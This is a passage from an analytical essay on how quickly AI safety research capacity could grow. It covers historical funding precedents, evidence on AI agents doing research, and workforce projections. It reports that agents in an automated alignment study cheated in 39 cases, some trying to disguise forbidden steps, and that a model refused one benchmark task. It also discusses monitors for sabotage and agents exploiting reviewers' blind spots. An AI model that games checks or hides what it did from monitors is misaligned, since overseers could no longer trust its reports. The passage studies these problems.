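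Both could be right, because new money can still draw scientists away from other work. The precedent suggests that AI safety could grow quickly. Machine learning is a much larger field, and some of its researchers could switch to safety in months. The precedent is weaker evidence that their research would be good, because grant counts show only that scientists moved to where the funding was.

The Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn–Lugar, by contrast spent its money slowly, even though its goal was urgent and the Soviet weapons were there to destroy. A 1991 law let the Pentagon transfer up to $400 million from its existing budget, and Congress made another $400 million available for 1993, according to *Soviet Nuclear Weapon*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, from October 1994, reports that by June of that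 year, two and a half years after the law passed, officials had committed $223 million of a planned $969 million and paid out only about $50 million, or about 5% of the planned total.

The delays in aid to Russia had mostly administrative causes. *Dribbling aid to Russia* lists conditions in the law, the need to take funds from other accounts, and competitive bidding for contracts. More specialists in dismantling missiles would not have solved any of these problems. An international programme to verify limits on AI could face similar delays, since it would also need agreements with foreign governments before it could spend much.

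Congress complained about the programme's slow start but kept funding it, and later results showed that ending it after two years would have been premature. The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* puts Pentagon funding at $300 million to $400 million a year through 1998, and slightly more after that. By 2003, the Pentagon had helped destroy 463 Russian nuclear submarines, long-range bombers and strategic missiles, according to a later GAO report also titled *Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

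Operation Warp Speed shows how a government can spend large sums quickly without first building a workforce. The United States launched it in May 2020 to speed up COVID-19 vaccines and had put roughly $18 billion into it by the end of the year. Most of the money went to companies that already had scientists and factories, or could hire contractors who did. The government ordered doses and paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines that December. Delivery was slower. Officials had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year, but Americans had received about 3 million doses by then.

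Companies can only deliver what they know how to make. In 2004, under Project BioShield, the US government ordered $877 million worth of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small company that had never brought a vaccine to market. It cancelled the contract two years later, after VaxGen missed a deadline to start a clinical trial. The government had agreed to pay on delivery, so its main loss was time.

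Parts of AI safety would suit the Warp Speed approach. A government could order secure data centres, audits, screening of DNA orders or hospital software repairs from existing companies and check that they delivered. It could not order a solution to alignment this way, because nobody can yet write a specification that an inspector could check. Prizes or advance orders for narrower results, such as a monitor that catches a stated share of sabotage attempts, might work better.

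### Can money buy AI labour instead?

AI agents could get around the shortage of specialists. AI safety organisations buy only a tiny share of the world's AI services, so buying more would hardly affect the price. This means e in the formula is close to infinite.

AI companies already use agents this way on a large scale. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's main internal platform.

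These are the company's own estimates, and leading a task doesn't show how much faster the research goes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating that question at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

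More labour does not speed up research in proportion. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that each researcher's output had more than doubled, assuming the code was as good as before, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double overall AI progress. Experiments still need computing power and time, however quickly staff write the code.

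AI has also become good at deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this separately from coding. In each of eight tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist attacks, a model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI agent did all the coding. The same coding agent worked for 24 human experts, at least two per task. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training and running AI.

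The best expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, and the experts cost about 30 times as much. With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the computing ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. However, Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration in the quality of the final results, which has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

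Each task gave the experts and models a problem worth solving, so they did not have to find one, and they got quick feedback on every attempt. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. Safety researchers who study attacks or dangerous behaviour may run into refusals more often than other customers, and could need special access from the companies.

### Automated safety research

The best evidence on safety work itself comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, teams of five AI agents tried to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around safeguards. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on one chip and shared the results with each other, repeating this process for up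 to 48 hours.

The agents reduced all ten faults. For each, their top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on larger models. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours, and did so on all seven faults the researchers tackled.

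The contest favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for dividing the work between people and AI, not as a direct comparison. The agents were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each to run, against the $150 an hour that the researchers received. Running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, less than one researcher's pay for an eight-hour day, though this excludes the chips for the experiments. On the same basis, $1 million would keep 28 agents working around the clock for a year.

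A second experiment came closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test for the same ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The test covered no other faults, so the small gap does not mean the two versions were almost equally safe overall.

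Other groups are automating more of the process. *ReSI* (2026) describes a loop in which agents identify a model's weaknesses and develop ways to correct them. Every update has to pass a check on several measures at once. The check is set in advance, so the agents can't loosen it, but an update can still pass with a danger that the check doesn't measure.

### Who chooses the problems and checks the results?

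The same limitation applies to the ten faults, which researchers already knew how to measure. Somebody has to notice a new kind of failure and build a test for it before agents can work on it. People still seem to matter a great deal in that work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that the best results come from agents and people working together, with people especially important in forming ideas.

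That seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that agents did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea. The tasks probably explain the different results. Their agents had to improve a given score, while the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* had to help decide what was worth measuring.

Checking also takes time. The agents in the ten-fault study produced 1,601 methods, each with a short paper explaining it. A person spending an hour on each paper would need about a year to read them all. AI monitors checked them instead and found 39 cases of cheating. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and in some, an agent had tried to disguise a forbidden step. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so more determined cheating could be harder to catch.

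*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) argues that automated research could mislead people even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Its main concern is tasks without a clear standard of success on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a laboratory result implies about a model in the real world, or which lines of research deserve more effort. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. They may also make mistakes unlike human ones, such as giving a test for hidden scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

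Combining results is also difficult. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If they share a blind spot, it is still 10%. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand agents may provide much less reassurance than a thousand people with different training. In most sciences, later experiments correct such errors, but in alignment a company might discover the error only after releasing a dangerous system.

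This argument is mainly about future systems much more capable than people, and today's agents can still write code, run experiments and search for faults that people know how to recognise. But the argument suggests that the shortage of experienced researchers would matter more as agents take over the rest of the work.

Evidence from programming supports this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, and that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better. If choosing problems and checking results take 30% of a researcher's time, AI can raise that researcher's output at most 3.3-fold, even if it does everything else instantly.

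Agents are improving at this kind of judgement too, so the 30% could shrink. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects, and Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But the same progress helps people who make AI more capable, and they have far more computing power. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing for safety, and 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out itself. The company called these figures conservative because they exclude work that helped safety and capability equally. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

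### Growth over one, three and five years

The scenarios below start from the extrapolated 1,450 FTE for December 2026 and count people, not agents. Starting from the wider estimate of 3,000 people would roughly double every figure.

| Scenario | Growth a year | December 2027 | December 2029 | December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20% | 1,740 | 2,510 | 3,610 |
| Middle | 40% for three years, then 25% | 2,030 | 3,980 | 6,220 |
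| Fast | 70%, then 60% for two years, then 40% | 2,470 | 6,310 | 12,370 |

The workforce would therefore grow by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 in one year, 1.7 to 4.4 in three years and 2.5 to 8.5 in five. The rates are judgements based on the field's past growth and the precedents, and the five-year figures are much less certain than the one-year ones.

The slow scenario assumes that AI share prices fall, donors give less than they have promised and governments add little. Growth then stays close to the 21% a year that McAleese estimated for technical staff. In the middle scenario, philanthropists keep giving at about the 2026 level or more, and the field keeps growing at 40% a year, the rate implied by the 2022 and 2025 counts. That rate is also close to the fastest the field can grow if each experienced researcher trains one newcomer at a time. Growth slows after three years because employers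 have by then hired the people who are easiest to recruit.

The fast scenario requires governments to add billions of dollars by about 2028 and employers to recruit heavily from software, cybersecurity and policy, much as biodefence drew in microbiologists. The field would need almost 2,400 more people in 2029 alone, about as many as all the research fellowship programmes expect to take in 2026. Without so many recruits from other professions, most of the money would go into higher pay.

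Spending in 2029 would be $2 billion in the slow scenario, $3.2 billion in the middle one and $5 billion in the fast one. This assumes $800,000 per person, which includes computing and is within the present range. Spending in the middle scenario would pass the narrow total for nuclear risk reduction in its third year. No scenario would reach the $11.7 billion middle total for pandemic preparedness by 2031 unless governments also bought a lot of equipment or computing, or paid existing companies for finished work.

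Rapid hiring would also leave the field with fewer experienced people per newcomer. In December 2029, the only people with three years in AI safety will be those who work in it now or have returned to it. If nobody leaves, they would make up 58% of the workforce in the slow scenario, 36% in the middle one and 23% in the fast one.
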